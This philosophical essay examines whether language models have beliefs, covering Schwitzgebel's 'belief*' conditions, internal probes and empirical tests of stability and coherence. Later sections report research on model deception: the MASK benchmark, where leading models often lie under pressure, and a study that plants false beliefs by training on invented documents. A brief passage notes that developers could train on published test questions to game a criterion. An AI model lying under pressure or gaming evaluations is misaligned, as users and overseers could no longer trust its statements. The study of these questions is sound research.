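The best evidence against relying on expert judgment comes from Paul Meehl, a psychologist and practicing clinician. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those from a statistical formula, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

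Later reviews have supported him. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. Experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies, and more experience did not help them. In a 2013 review of hiring and college admissions, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that when experts combined information about job applicants in their heads, their assessments correlated at 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 when a formula combined the same information.

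The formulas can be very simple. Lewis Goldberg (1965) asked clinicians to judge from the results of a personality questionnaire whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. They were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. Goldberg then added three of the questionnaire's scores, subtracted two others and applied a cut-off, which gave the right answer 70% of the time. The formula's main advantage over people is that it always gives the same answer for the same scores.

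These results are a serious problem for the view that experts should weigh up a person's dispositions by intuition. They suggest that once people have collected the evidence, they should usually let a formula combine it. Experts are still useful, because someone has to decide what to measure, and the measurements are often human ratings. In Goldberg's study, the "right answer" was itself a diagnosis that other clinicians had made.

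Meehl allowed one exception. If a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the movies tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should overrule the formula. This resembles an excused deviation, and Schwitzgebel could say that the expertise he has in mind is the ability to recognize endlessly many such exceptions. But experts tend to see too many of them. In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula made more mistakes than they corrected.

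A formula also needs an outcome to predict. If a student wants to know how Juliet will grade black students next year, a formula based on her past grades would probably do better than a colleague's impression of her. But it wouldn't show whether she believes in racial equality, and predicting how she would argue in a debate would require a different formula. So Meehl's results favor exact methods for each specific question. They help less with defining belief exactly, because no later event reveals whether Juliet believed in racial equality all along.

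### How people ascribe belief in mixed cases

Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013) asked ordinary people about several in-between cases. In one, Kate has studied hard for a history exam but panics when she has to give the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. She correctly writes "1603" but feels that she is only guessing. Nearly nine in ten people said that Kate knew the answer, but fewer than four in ten of those asked about belief said that she believed it.

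Dylan Murray, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood (2013) found further cases where people were more willing to say that someone knew something than that they believed it. In one, a student raised to think that the sun goes around the Earth answers in an exam that the Earth goes around the sun. Murray and colleagues suggest that people take belief to involve conviction, and not just having the information. If so, conviction is more central to the ordinary stereotype of belief than Schwitzgebel's long list of dispositions might suggest.

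Part of the disagreement about Kate may come from ambiguity, which a clearer question can remove. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer (2013) argued that "believes" can refer either to what someone is thinking at the moment or to what she retains over time. When they worded the question to bring out the lasting sense, most people said Kate did believe the answer. Researchers who want to measure how vague "believes" is would first have to settle which sense they mean.

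Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri (2014) studied whether ordinary people think that patients with delusions believe what they say. The patients they described said, for example, that an impostor had replaced someone close to them, but did not act as if they believed it. Philosophers, including Tumulty, often treat these as doubtful or marginal cases of belief. In five studies, ordinary people said that the patients did believe it. Their judgments depended more on what the patients said than on what the patients did.

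This result is awkward for Schwitzgebel, who by default lets the judgment of educated speakers determine the stereotype. He could reply that sincere assertion is one of the central dispositions, so a patient with that disposition may match the stereotype well enough. But then people would probably also say that Juliet believes in racial equality, since she is sincere too. Schwitzgebel prefers not to say this, largely for moral reasons, and a moral reason for changing how we use a word is not evidence of expertise in using it.

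A split in answers may also have different causes. If 40% of people say that Kate believes the answer, people on each side may hold firm views, or most may be unsure and pick an answer almost at random. Asking the same people twice can distinguish these cases, and Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg did this with everyday categories in 1978. Nearly everyone agreed about typical members and about things that clearly did not belong, and gave the same answers a month later. People disagreed mostly about moderately typical items. For example, 16 of the 30 participants said that a stroke was a disease, and 11 of the 30 had changed their answer by the second session.

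A person changing their mind about a case is a better sign that it is borderline than two people disagreeing, because the two may have learned the word differently. If a case is truly borderline, an expert who gives a firm yes or no has not understood it better than one who hesitates. Forcing a choice between "believes" and "doesn't believe" in such cases would make good judges look unreliable. Allowing "in between" as a third answer would help, although judges might then disagree about where that category begins.

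Philosophers who specialize in belief, including Gendler, Hunter and Schwitzgebel, disagree about Juliet. This is not a controlled test of expertise, since each of them is defending a theory. Their disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because all of them can expect Juliet to argue sincerely for equality and to grade some of her students unfairly. They disagree about which of these facts the word "believes" should be used to describe.

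## Imprecise and exact criteria for belief in machines

The philosophers who disagree about Juliet agree that she has beliefs, but they disagree about whether language models have any. A language model is a program that takes in some text and calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train a model on a huge amount of text and then usually adjust it so that people rate its answers more highly.

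### Why Schwitzgebel introduces belief*

Because the stereotype for a belief includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, Schwitzgebel concludes that an entity with no such experiences could be an in-between believer at best, however well its behavior fit the stereotype. We would therefore have to know whether a language model is conscious before we could say it fully believes anything. He says most scientists think no artificial system is conscious yet, but he expects this consensus to break down, perhaps soon, and doubts that any theory of consciousness will settle the matter until long afterwards.

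People need ways to tell each other how machines will behave. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that helps a nurse. To distinguish a robot that will go straight to the drawer with the pills from one that will have to search, people naturally say that only the first "knows" where the pills are. If someone moves the pills while that robot is out of the room, and it later goes back to the old drawer, people will say it "thinks" they are still there.

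The concept of belief* allows people to talk this way without taking a position on consciousness. A system has a belief* if it is disposed to behave in the right ways and to enter inner states that we can characterize by the behavior they lead to. Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk eventually, so that "believes" comes to mean "believes*". They would still argue about whether robots are conscious, but would need other words to do it.

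Belief* does not require consciousness, but it remains vague. A model that everyone agreed was unconscious could still be a borderline case of belief*.

### The five conditions

Schwitzgebel gives five conditions under which a language model has a belief* that P, where P can be any proposition. His examples are that Paris is the capital of France and that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. (Manganese has atomic number 25, iron 26 and cobalt 27.) The illustrations in this table are invented:

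| Condition | Paris | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|
| The model consistently outputs P, or something similar, when someone asks about it directly. | It names Paris however the user words the question. | It names cobalt when a user asks what is two places to the right of manganese. |
| It frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing. | It explains that Paris is the capital when a user asks where to find most foreign embassies in France. | It mentions cobalt's position when a user asks how the metals near manganese are arranged. |
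| It rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from P. | It does not name Lyon or claim to be unsure. | It does not name iron or claim to be unsure. |
| When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to the text, it commonly outputs that too, or gets ready to. | Given that the Louvre is in Paris, it infers that the Louvre is in the French capital. | Given that manganese has atomic number 25, it infers that cobalt has 27. |
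| These dispositions are relatively stable unless new evidence against P appears. | It still names Paris after a user asks, "Are you sure?" | It still names cobalt after the same question. |

None of the conditions contains a figure, so "consistently", "frequently", "rarely", "commonly" and "relatively" leave open how often a model may fail. It is also unclear what counts as new evidence. "Are you sure?" is hardly evidence, but a user who claims to be a chemist and insists on iron is offering some. Schwitzgebel adds that one could refine the conditions or add others. He presents them as enough for belief*, not as strictly necessary, but later treats failure to meet them as a reason to deny that a model has a belief*.

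In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese. It first answered iron, giving it the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. On other occasions it was simply right or simply wrong. OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.5 was similarly unsteady about whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel concluded that these models probably had no beliefs* on such matters. However, he found that language models gave stable answers about Paris and connected them well with other facts, which he thought was probably enough for belief*. Newer models have since replaced both models he tried, so his trials illustrate how to apply the conditions but are not evidence about current systems.

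He thinks the practical difficulty is telling where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins, and he doubts that any bright line will help. He suggests that an ascription need only be good enough, in the relevant respects, for the purpose at hand. Suppose a model names cobalt in 90 conversations out of 100. A student checking her homework can reasonably say that the model knows where cobalt is, but an engineer whose software will order chemicals based on the answer, with nobody checking, should not rely on it.

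*Are language models rational?* (2024) warns against moving too quickly from "the model knows that Paris is the capital" to "the model believes it". We may be able to learn a fact from a model merely because it contains the information, which is not the same as believing it. An atlas also contains the fact about Paris but has no beliefs. Schwitzgebel's conditions exclude the atlas because it never draws conclusions or answers questions in new words. Those conditions would not satisfy someone who thinks that belief also requires a special kind of inner state.

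### Looking for belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that we can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behavior alone. Researchers can encourage people to report their beliefs honestly, for example by paying someone who reports credence x in a claim 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is 0.7, she can expect 79 cents by reporting 0.7 but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain. A model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. But researchers can observe and alter everything that happens inside a model, which they cannot do with a brain.

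One way to look inside is with a probe, a separate program that receives some of the model's internal numbers while it processes a sentence. The probe never sees the sentence, and has to work out from the numbers whether the model treats it as true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. They propose four requirements for saying that a probe has found something like belief:

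- Accuracy: the states that the probe reads as "true" should mostly correspond to truths, on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the readings should fit together logically and survive rewording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
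- Use: the model should rely on these states in deciding what to output.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state. In one invented example, a buyer wants to save money, and the model recommends a $50 record player over a $75 one. Researchers then change the state that represents "75 is bigger than 50" to mark the claim as false. If the model now recommends the $75 player, it was probably using that state.

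Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy is not enough, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. A probe may be detecting whether a sentence is "true and easy to check online", or something cruder, as they suspected when earlier probes failed on sentences containing "not". Coherence is not enough either, since "most Westerners believe this" may be about as coherent as "this is true".

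These requirements call for a different kind of evidence from Schwitzgebel's, but they are no more exact. Herrmann and Levinstein say that all four come in degrees, and that the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. They set no minimum for any of the four. They even make uniformity depend on the available tools, since states that look scattered today may look uniform once researchers have better ways of reading them.

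Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, whereas stability is Schwitzgebel's fifth condition. So the two proposals can differ on clear cases as well as borderline ones. A model that answered steadily and sensibly about Paris, but tracked the truth by a different method for every subject, would have a belief* but fail the test of uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept that it had beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation.

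### The probability behind coherent choices

Decision theory offers an exact definition of belief. In a post on what he calls "LLM psychology", the computer scientist Bryan Wilder uses a theorem by Leonard Savage. If an agent's preferences are coherent enough, it must act as though it were maximizing the expected value of its choices according to some set of probabilities. Wilder takes those probabilities to be the agent's beliefs.

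Suppose a model manages repairs and must choose between replacing a part for $10 and risking a larger bill if the part is faulty. If it minimizes average cost, it should replace the part whenever p × bill is more than $10, where p is its probability that the part is faulty. If it replaces the part when the bill would be $40, p must be at least 0.25. If it leaves the part alone when the bill would be $20, p must be at most 0.5. But if it also replaces the part when the bill would be $12, p must be at least 0.83. No single probability fits all three choices, so on this definition we cannot say what the model believes about the part.

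Wilder describes a further test, from a paper by his student Khurram Yamin, based on the idea that a belief should summarize everything the agent knows about the question. Suppose a model gives 100 parts the same probability of being faulty, but replaces the faulty ones more often than the others. It must be using information that the stated probability leaves out, so it fails the test. Wilder reports that strong models come close to passing such tests on simple tasks, and he thinks it is useful to say they have beliefs in those cases.

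He treats the definition as a matter of degree. At one extreme is an agent whose response to one situation doesn't help us predict its response to another, and at the other is a perfectly rational agent. He thinks we need this ideal because otherwise we could explain any behavior by supposing sufficiently strange beliefs and desires, but he admits that nobody fully lives up to it. Savage's theorem is exact about coherent agents, so anyone who applies it to real ones has to decide how close to coherent is close enough, and the vagueness moves from "believes" to "sufficiently coherent".

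The definition also gives a probability, not a yes or no. For a definite answer, we could say that a model believes whatever it considers at least 90% likely. But if it gives two unrelated claims a 92% chance each, it gives only about an 85% chance (0.92 × 0.92) that both are true. It would then believe each claim without believing that both are true. The same problem arises with any cut-off below certainty. Schwitzgebel's fourth condition avoids this because it requires only that a model "commonly" draw the conclusion.

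### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question in two. They first ask whether a language model has inner states that represent the world, using five conditions from rival theories of representation. The states should carry information about the world, affect what the model does, take part in recognizable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection, which training arguably is. They argue that language models satisfy all five.

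The second question is whether models have robust dispositions to act, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider unsettled. They quote a standard view from Robert Stalnaker, that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. On this view, a model without anything like desires would have no beliefs, though it could still have a belief* that Paris is the capital of France. Goldstein and Levinstein think that producing text can count as acting, since a person who could only type would still have beliefs. They are also impressed by programs that use language models to plan and carry out long coding tasks. But users set those programs' goals, each session starts afresh, and small changes in the instructions can change how a model behaves.

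They call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its shifting answers may be lies.

The first reply could explain why a model names iron in one conversation and cobalt in the next, but not why Claude 3.7 Sonnet named both in a single answer. It also raises Wilder's question of whether the believer is the underlying model, the model with a developer's instructions, or the model with a whole conversation behind it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favors a virtual entity tied to a single thread of conversation. The choice affects Schwitzgebel's fifth condition. Suppose a model's first answer varies between conversations, but the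 model always keeps to that answer within each one. The believer is then stable on Chalmers's view, but unstable if it is the model itself. The everyday concept of belief does not settle this, because a person does not run thousands of conversations at once from the same starting point.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, is more cautious about the word "believes." He argues that it ordinarily applies to agents that move about in the world and can check their beliefs against it, and that a bare language model fundamentally only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what a system is trained to do does not determine how it does it. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, and as a result people came to track the truth in some areas. This answers the point about prediction well, but not the point about checking. A model that only produces text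 cannot look in the drawer for the pills. Schwitzgebel's robot can, and a coding program that opens a file to see what it contains is also checking, in a sense. Shanahan's caution therefore applies most clearly to models without such tools.

### Quasi-belief and finer categories

Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" to discuss models without deciding whether they have minds. A system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes P, according to an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretivists offer this as a theory of belief itself, while Chalmers only stipulates it as the definition of his term. He thinks a core of consistent behavior is enough for a model to have many quasi-beliefs, even if it has none on subjects where its answers conflict. Like Schwitzgebel, he does not say how large the core must be.

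The programmer Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about its users. He feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a model's beliefs are real. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly complains that interpretivism ascribes too many mental states to machines. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that every viable theory that bases belief only on behavior or interpretability counts "language agents" (programs built around a language model) as believers, and that many of these theories also count simpler systems that produce no language.

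These complaints are about how easily something qualifies as having beliefs, not about vagueness. The criterion "Anything that reports the temperature correctly to within one degree believes that it is that temperature" is fairly exact, yet every decent thermometer meets it. A vague criterion can be strict, as "answers almost perfectly under every kind of questioning" would be. Critics who want to exclude ELIZA therefore need a stricter criterion, which need not be more exact.

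Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more sympathetic to exactness. He agrees with Patricia and Paul Churchland that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms with much of the vagueness of ordinary language. To explain AI systems well, researchers may have to replace them with "more precise categories", and perhaps refine "probability" and "goal" too. He hopes that researchers will one day be able to keep a running log of a system's most relevant beliefs and goals. But he allows for in-between cases. If a model's answer depends on how the question is asked, he suggests treating the model as Schwitzgebel treats people who are in between believing something and not believing it, perhaps by attributing beliefs that hold only in certain contexts.

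Researchers could also record a rate for each of Schwitzgebel's five conditions. A model might name cobalt in 98% of direct questions but use the fact correctly in only 70% of the problems that depend on it. These two figures are more informative than "it believes this" or "it is in between", much as graded scores for personality traits predict more than categories do, and neither figure requires a cut-off. Rates like these are a stronger alternative to the vague concept than a sharp boundary would be, although few people would want to read five percentages for every question about what a chatbot knows.

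### Who decides what is good enough

A standard of "good enough for the purpose" is open to abuse. A company might advertise that its model knows tax law and then, when a customer sues over bad advice, argue that a language model does not know or believe anything. It could defend both statements by saying they served different purposes. Relatedly, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reports that critics who reject all talk of minds in language models often warn that treating models as human can lead people to trust them when they should not.

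Schwitzgebel's advice offers some protection, as long as speakers name the purpose. For example, a teacher can check the claim that a model knows the periodic table well enough to help with homework much more easily than the claim that it "knows chemistry".

An exact criterion would make the company's inconsistency easier to point out, but companies could exploit it in other ways. If a model counted as knowing tax law whenever it answered 95 of 100 published questions correctly, its developers could train it on those questions. Independent examiners who write new questions would be a better safeguard than an exact criterion, and they would be useful whether the criterion was exact or imprecise.

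### Whether skill with people carries over

People learn to ascribe beliefs mainly by dealing with one another, so any expertise they have may not carry over to machines. A student who knows the atomic numbers of manganese and cobalt can nearly always say how far apart the two elements are, so a teacher can infer a good deal from one correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer about cobalt shows that a language model can display one such ability and fail at the other within a few lines. Herrmann and Levinstein note that models lack the evolutionary and cultural history that gives people common ground. Chalmers warns that applying the principles of human psychology to AI may be misleading.

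This is a good reason to distrust first impressions of a model. Even trained judges of people often disagree about mixed cases, and such cases may be more common among models. Users can learn from experience which of a model's abilities go together, but some of what they learn may not apply to the next version.

An exact test would still require this expertise, because someone has to choose the questions. A person who assumes that a model with one ability also has the related ones, as a student would, may choose too few. She might ask only for cobalt's atomic number and get a precise score that is little evidence of whether the model can use the fact.

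### Telling a lie from a mistake

A person lies, roughly, when she says something she believes to be false. Researchers who want to know whether a model is lying therefore need to know what it believes, and an answer of "in between" does not help them much. Herrmann and Levinstein give detecting deception as one reason to measure belief in models, although they do not claim that it requires a sharp boundary.

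Suppose a model tells a user that iron is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. If it gives the correct answer, cobalt, in almost all other conversations, it may be lying to this user. If it answers cobalt only 60% of the time, the answer it gave this user is probably a mistake.

The five conditions also have a problem unrelated to their vagueness. They concern what a model outputs or is preparing to output, so a model that always named iron, drew the matching conclusions and never slipped would have a belief* in iron, even if it did this to deceive people. When Schwitzgebel discusses human belief, he can treat a lie as an excused deviation. The list for belief* does not explicitly allow for excuses, though he leaves room for further conditions. To apply such a condition, researchers would need to see how the model behaves when it has nothing to gain from deception,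 or look inside it as Herrmann and Levinstein propose.

Researchers can still get definite results by choosing a threshold for a particular test. They might first ask each question in 100 conversations where the model has no reason to deceive. If the model gives the true answer at least 95 times, they treat a false answer in the main test as a possible lie. Otherwise, they drop the question. They can use this threshold without claiming that belief begins at 95%.

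Such a threshold is less reliable than it looks when the model's true rate on a question is close to it. A question will pass about 62% of the time if the true rate is 95%, and about 29% of the time if it is 93%. Researchers should therefore publish the rates along with the verdicts.

### Different tasks, different thresholds

Human belief would not pass an exact test either. People contradict themselves, forget what they said and miss obvious conclusions, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Schwitzgebel makes this point when warning against expecting too much of models, as do Herrmann and Levinstein. It is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency from a machine, but it does not show that imprecision is useful. A critic could accept that people are inconsistent and still want an agreed limit on how inconsistent a believer can be.

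The better argument for leaving the concept open is that errors do much more harm in some uses than in others. The student with chemistry homework can tolerate a model that is wrong one time in ten. A hospital with a robot that fetches pills might accept one failure in a thousand, and might care much more about whether the robot detects that someone has moved the pills than about how well it describes the drawer. The hospital's limit would stop the student from saying that her model knows where cobalt is, but applying her looser limit in the hospital could endanger patients.

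Strict thresholds also take many trials to check. If a model answers a question correctly in all of 100 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it errs less than once in a thousand trials, the hospital would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and they would have to resemble the situations the robot will face.

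## What tests of language models show about where their beliefs begin and end

Experiments on language models usually test one or two of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* at a time. Researchers have to decide what counts as passing each test, and the verdict often depends on that decision.

### Holding a position under pressure

Schwitzgebel's last condition is that a model's dispositions should be relatively stable unless new evidence appears. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed models to give up claims that few people seriously doubt. A user told each model that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false or that 2 + 2 = 5. When the model objected, the user kept pressing without offering evidence, by arguing that a program can only repeat its training data, asking the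 model to trust a friend, using its earlier concessions against it or accusing it of evasion.

Sokol and colleagues looked for core beliefs, which people protect even when they can't answer an objection. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had five conversations about each claim and failed if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgment in any of them.

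All the older models failed, typically within three to eight turns. In a supplement to the paper, Sokol and colleagues report that of the newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted on all five subjects, while GPT-5-mini gave way on all five. But they report in the revised paper that every model eventually gave way on every claim. To defeat the most resistant ones, the researchers added skeptical arguments about knowledge and then criticized the way the models were arguing. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on how long the researchers kept trying.

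The rule that one failure is enough is also very strict. A model that gave way in one conversation in ten would have a 41% chance of failing at least once in five, if the conversations were independent. They probably were not, because the researchers set the models to generate text with as little randomness as possible. Sokol and colleagues do not report how often each model gave way, so we can't tell how the results would change if the rule required, say, three failures out of five.

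What counts as giving way also matters. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to adopt a "friendly" personality, it ended a long argument about the moon landing by suspending judgment, and gave 50% when it had to choose a number. It would have passed under a rule that counted only acceptance of the false claim. Gemini 3 Pro said that evolution was false but took this back under further pressure, so it would also have passed under a rule based only on its final answer.

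Some replies are borderline cases. GPT-5-mini said that "for our purposes" the Earth was flat, which the researchers counted as giving way. GPT-5.2 offered to treat a flat Earth as a premise for the conversation while insisting that it was false, which they counted as resisting. GPT-5.2's reply is clear, but GPT-5-mini may only have been playing along. A person who agrees with a persistent stranger just to end an argument still believes what she did before. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that a model was pretending without saying so, and they tested no people for comparison.

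This is good evidence that the models do not maintain these claims under every kind of pressure. It is weaker evidence that they lack a belief* that the Earth is round, because Schwitzgebel requires only relative stability, and a model that maintains the claim through many hostile turns arguably meets that requirement.

An easier test is to ask a model the same question several times. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports such a test, using questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models given extra training on a narrow task often did, including on questions about AI safety and their own inner states. According to *From Drift to Coherence*, the probabilities that models assign to multiple-choice answers drift at first when someone asks for repeated answers, but later settle down.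 The leading models therefore seem to meet the stability condition fairly well when nobody is trying to change their answers.

Stability is harder to check when a model has not written its position down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it, as in twenty questions. If it says that the object is alive and then that it is bigger than a dog, it could have had a horse in mind for the first answer and an oak tree for the second. Its answers would be consistent even though it had no single object in mind throughout.

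### What models say and what they do

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models revise their beliefs coherently and act on them. Suppose a model thinks there is a 30% chance that a package will be late. It then learns that the warehouse has sent a warning, which it does for 80% of late packages and 20% of others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability should rise to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. In the tests, the probabilities that models gave after new evidence differed from the ones their earlier answers implied by an average of up to 30%.

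They also let models bet. If a model thinks an event is 70% likely, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Pal and colleagues found that models often bet against their own beliefs, even when their answers were accurate or their probabilities well calibrated. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

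Checking only the direction of a bet is lenient, because the model doesn't have to bet the right amount. But it can be harsh when the ticket's price is close to the model's probability. If the ticket costs 60 cents, a model whose probability varies between 59% and 61% will sometimes appear to contradict itself. Bets against a firm belief are much better evidence of incoherence.

Newer studies are more favorable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that when models make decisions without knowing which of two situations they are in, the probabilities they state are relatively good measures of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose which experiments to run next, and the beliefs they stated agreed well with those the researchers inferred from those choices. Imran,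 Kendiukhov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger models' updates were generally more consistent with the theorem.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares beliefs that models stated during games with beliefs that researchers read from the models' internal activity. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the stated ones, but both kinds got worse as the games went on. A model could therefore act on its beliefs in a short task and fail to do so in a long one.

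*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that having coherent probabilities and acting consistently are also different requirements. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance and dry weather a 40% chance has made a mistake, but she may still take an umbrella because she expects rain. A test that required her probabilities to add up to 100% would miss that her action fits her belief.

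### Choices and the reasons models give for them

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, take their title from Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on outward patterns. They asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four features rated low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment). Neither option was better in every respect, so the models had to make a trade-off.

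They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without a period of reasoning before the answer. For each subject, they used choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight a model gave to each feature, and then predicted its choices on 100 new problems. The prediction came from this equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A. Each d is A's advantage on one feature, from −2 to 2, and each β is that feature's weight. The constant β₀ allows for a general tendency to choose A.

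Suppose β₀ is 0 and the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.4 for adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels worse on safety, two levels better on durability and equal on adherence. The total is 1.5 − 2 + 1.2 + 0 = 0.7, so the model has about a 67% chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes most in favor of A. If the model reports that durability mattered most, it has named the wrong feature, though only by a small margin (1.2 against 1.5).

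The equation correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. But the feature that a model named as most important was the one with the largest estimated contribution only 61.0% of the time. The named feature differed from the one with the largest contribution 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, but only 11.0% of the time where they were furthest apart. Much of the apparent failure therefore comes from requiring a single main reason when two were nearly equal.

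In 314 cases where the model's stated reason differed from the estimated one, the researchers removed each feature in turn. Removing the feature identified by the equation changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the feature the model had named. People also often misreport why they chose something, so this does not set models apart from believers in general.

Freedman and Toni conclude that models have only a weak, local form of superficial belief. They tested 24 combinations of model, reasoning setting and subject, but set no pass mark. If passing meant naming the right feature at least half the time, 19 combinations would pass. Seven would pass at 70%, and only two at 80%, both with GPT-5-mini choosing between policies. Nothing in the results favors one of these marks over another. Without choosing a mark, we can still see from the rates that we can predict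 what a model will choose better than we can trust its explanation.

### Probes and the four requirements

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, looked for beliefs inside models by applying Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements of accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. They trained probes both on a model's overall internal activity and on single attention heads, the components that let a model relate one word to others in the text. Their results were as follows:

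| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models distinguished true sentences from false ones well. |
| Use | Changing the internal activity that a probe had picked out reliably changed what the models did. |
| Coherence | The readings were only moderately coherent. |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found a way of reading truth that worked across subjects. |

The evidence for use is particularly valuable because it shows that the models rely on the states the probes detect. The result for uniformity depends on how researchers train the probe as well as on the model, because a probe trained on only one subject may pick up something peculiar to that subject.

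A cut-off would matter most for coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein set no minimum, so a moderate result neither passes nor fails. Mendozza and Søgaard think their findings support ascribing beliefs to models on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which holds that a belief is a state that plays the right role in a system. Someone who required near-perfect coherence could accept all their measurements and still reject that conclusion.

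Low coherence is also difficult to interpret. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes using several probes on the same claims and measuring how much their readings conflict. If every probe gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, the model has a coherent belief that the outcome is uncertain. If no set of probes gives consistent readings, the model may have no belief on the subject, or the probes may have failed to detect it. No cut-off on the measure of conflict could distinguish these two possibilities.

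### A yes-or-no rule for honesty

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure honesty separately from accuracy. They first ask about a model's belief in a neutral way, then pressure the model to say something else. They count the model as dishonest if it then contradicts that belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the test as having over 1,500 examples in six categories. In one category, the model is given private facts and encouraged to give the user a false account.

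Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure despite scoring well on tests of truthfulness. A yes-or-no rule for belief suits testing for lies because the researchers need to compare one statement with another.

Any such test has to deal with models whose neutral answers conflict. Suppose a model gives the true answer to a question 80% of the time, and the examiners ask it three times. If they require all three answers to agree, they will find no belief about 48% of the time. If they accept the majority answer, they will always find a belief, but it will be the false one about 10% of the time. The stricter rule also leaves an unsteady model with fewer beliefs to lie about, so it may get a higher honesty score than a steady model.

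For a model that gives the true answer 98% of the time, the two rules nearly always agree. All three answers will match in about 94% of cases.

### Measuring how deeply a model believes something

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a graded measure instead. They tried to give models false beliefs, then measured "belief depth" by testing whether a model applies the false claim in other tasks, maintains it under scrutiny, and represents it internally as it represents true claims.

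Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, one at a time. They compared three ways of getting the model to accept a claim: stating it in the model's instructions, editing the parts of the model that store a fact, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents in which the claim is true. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the truth.

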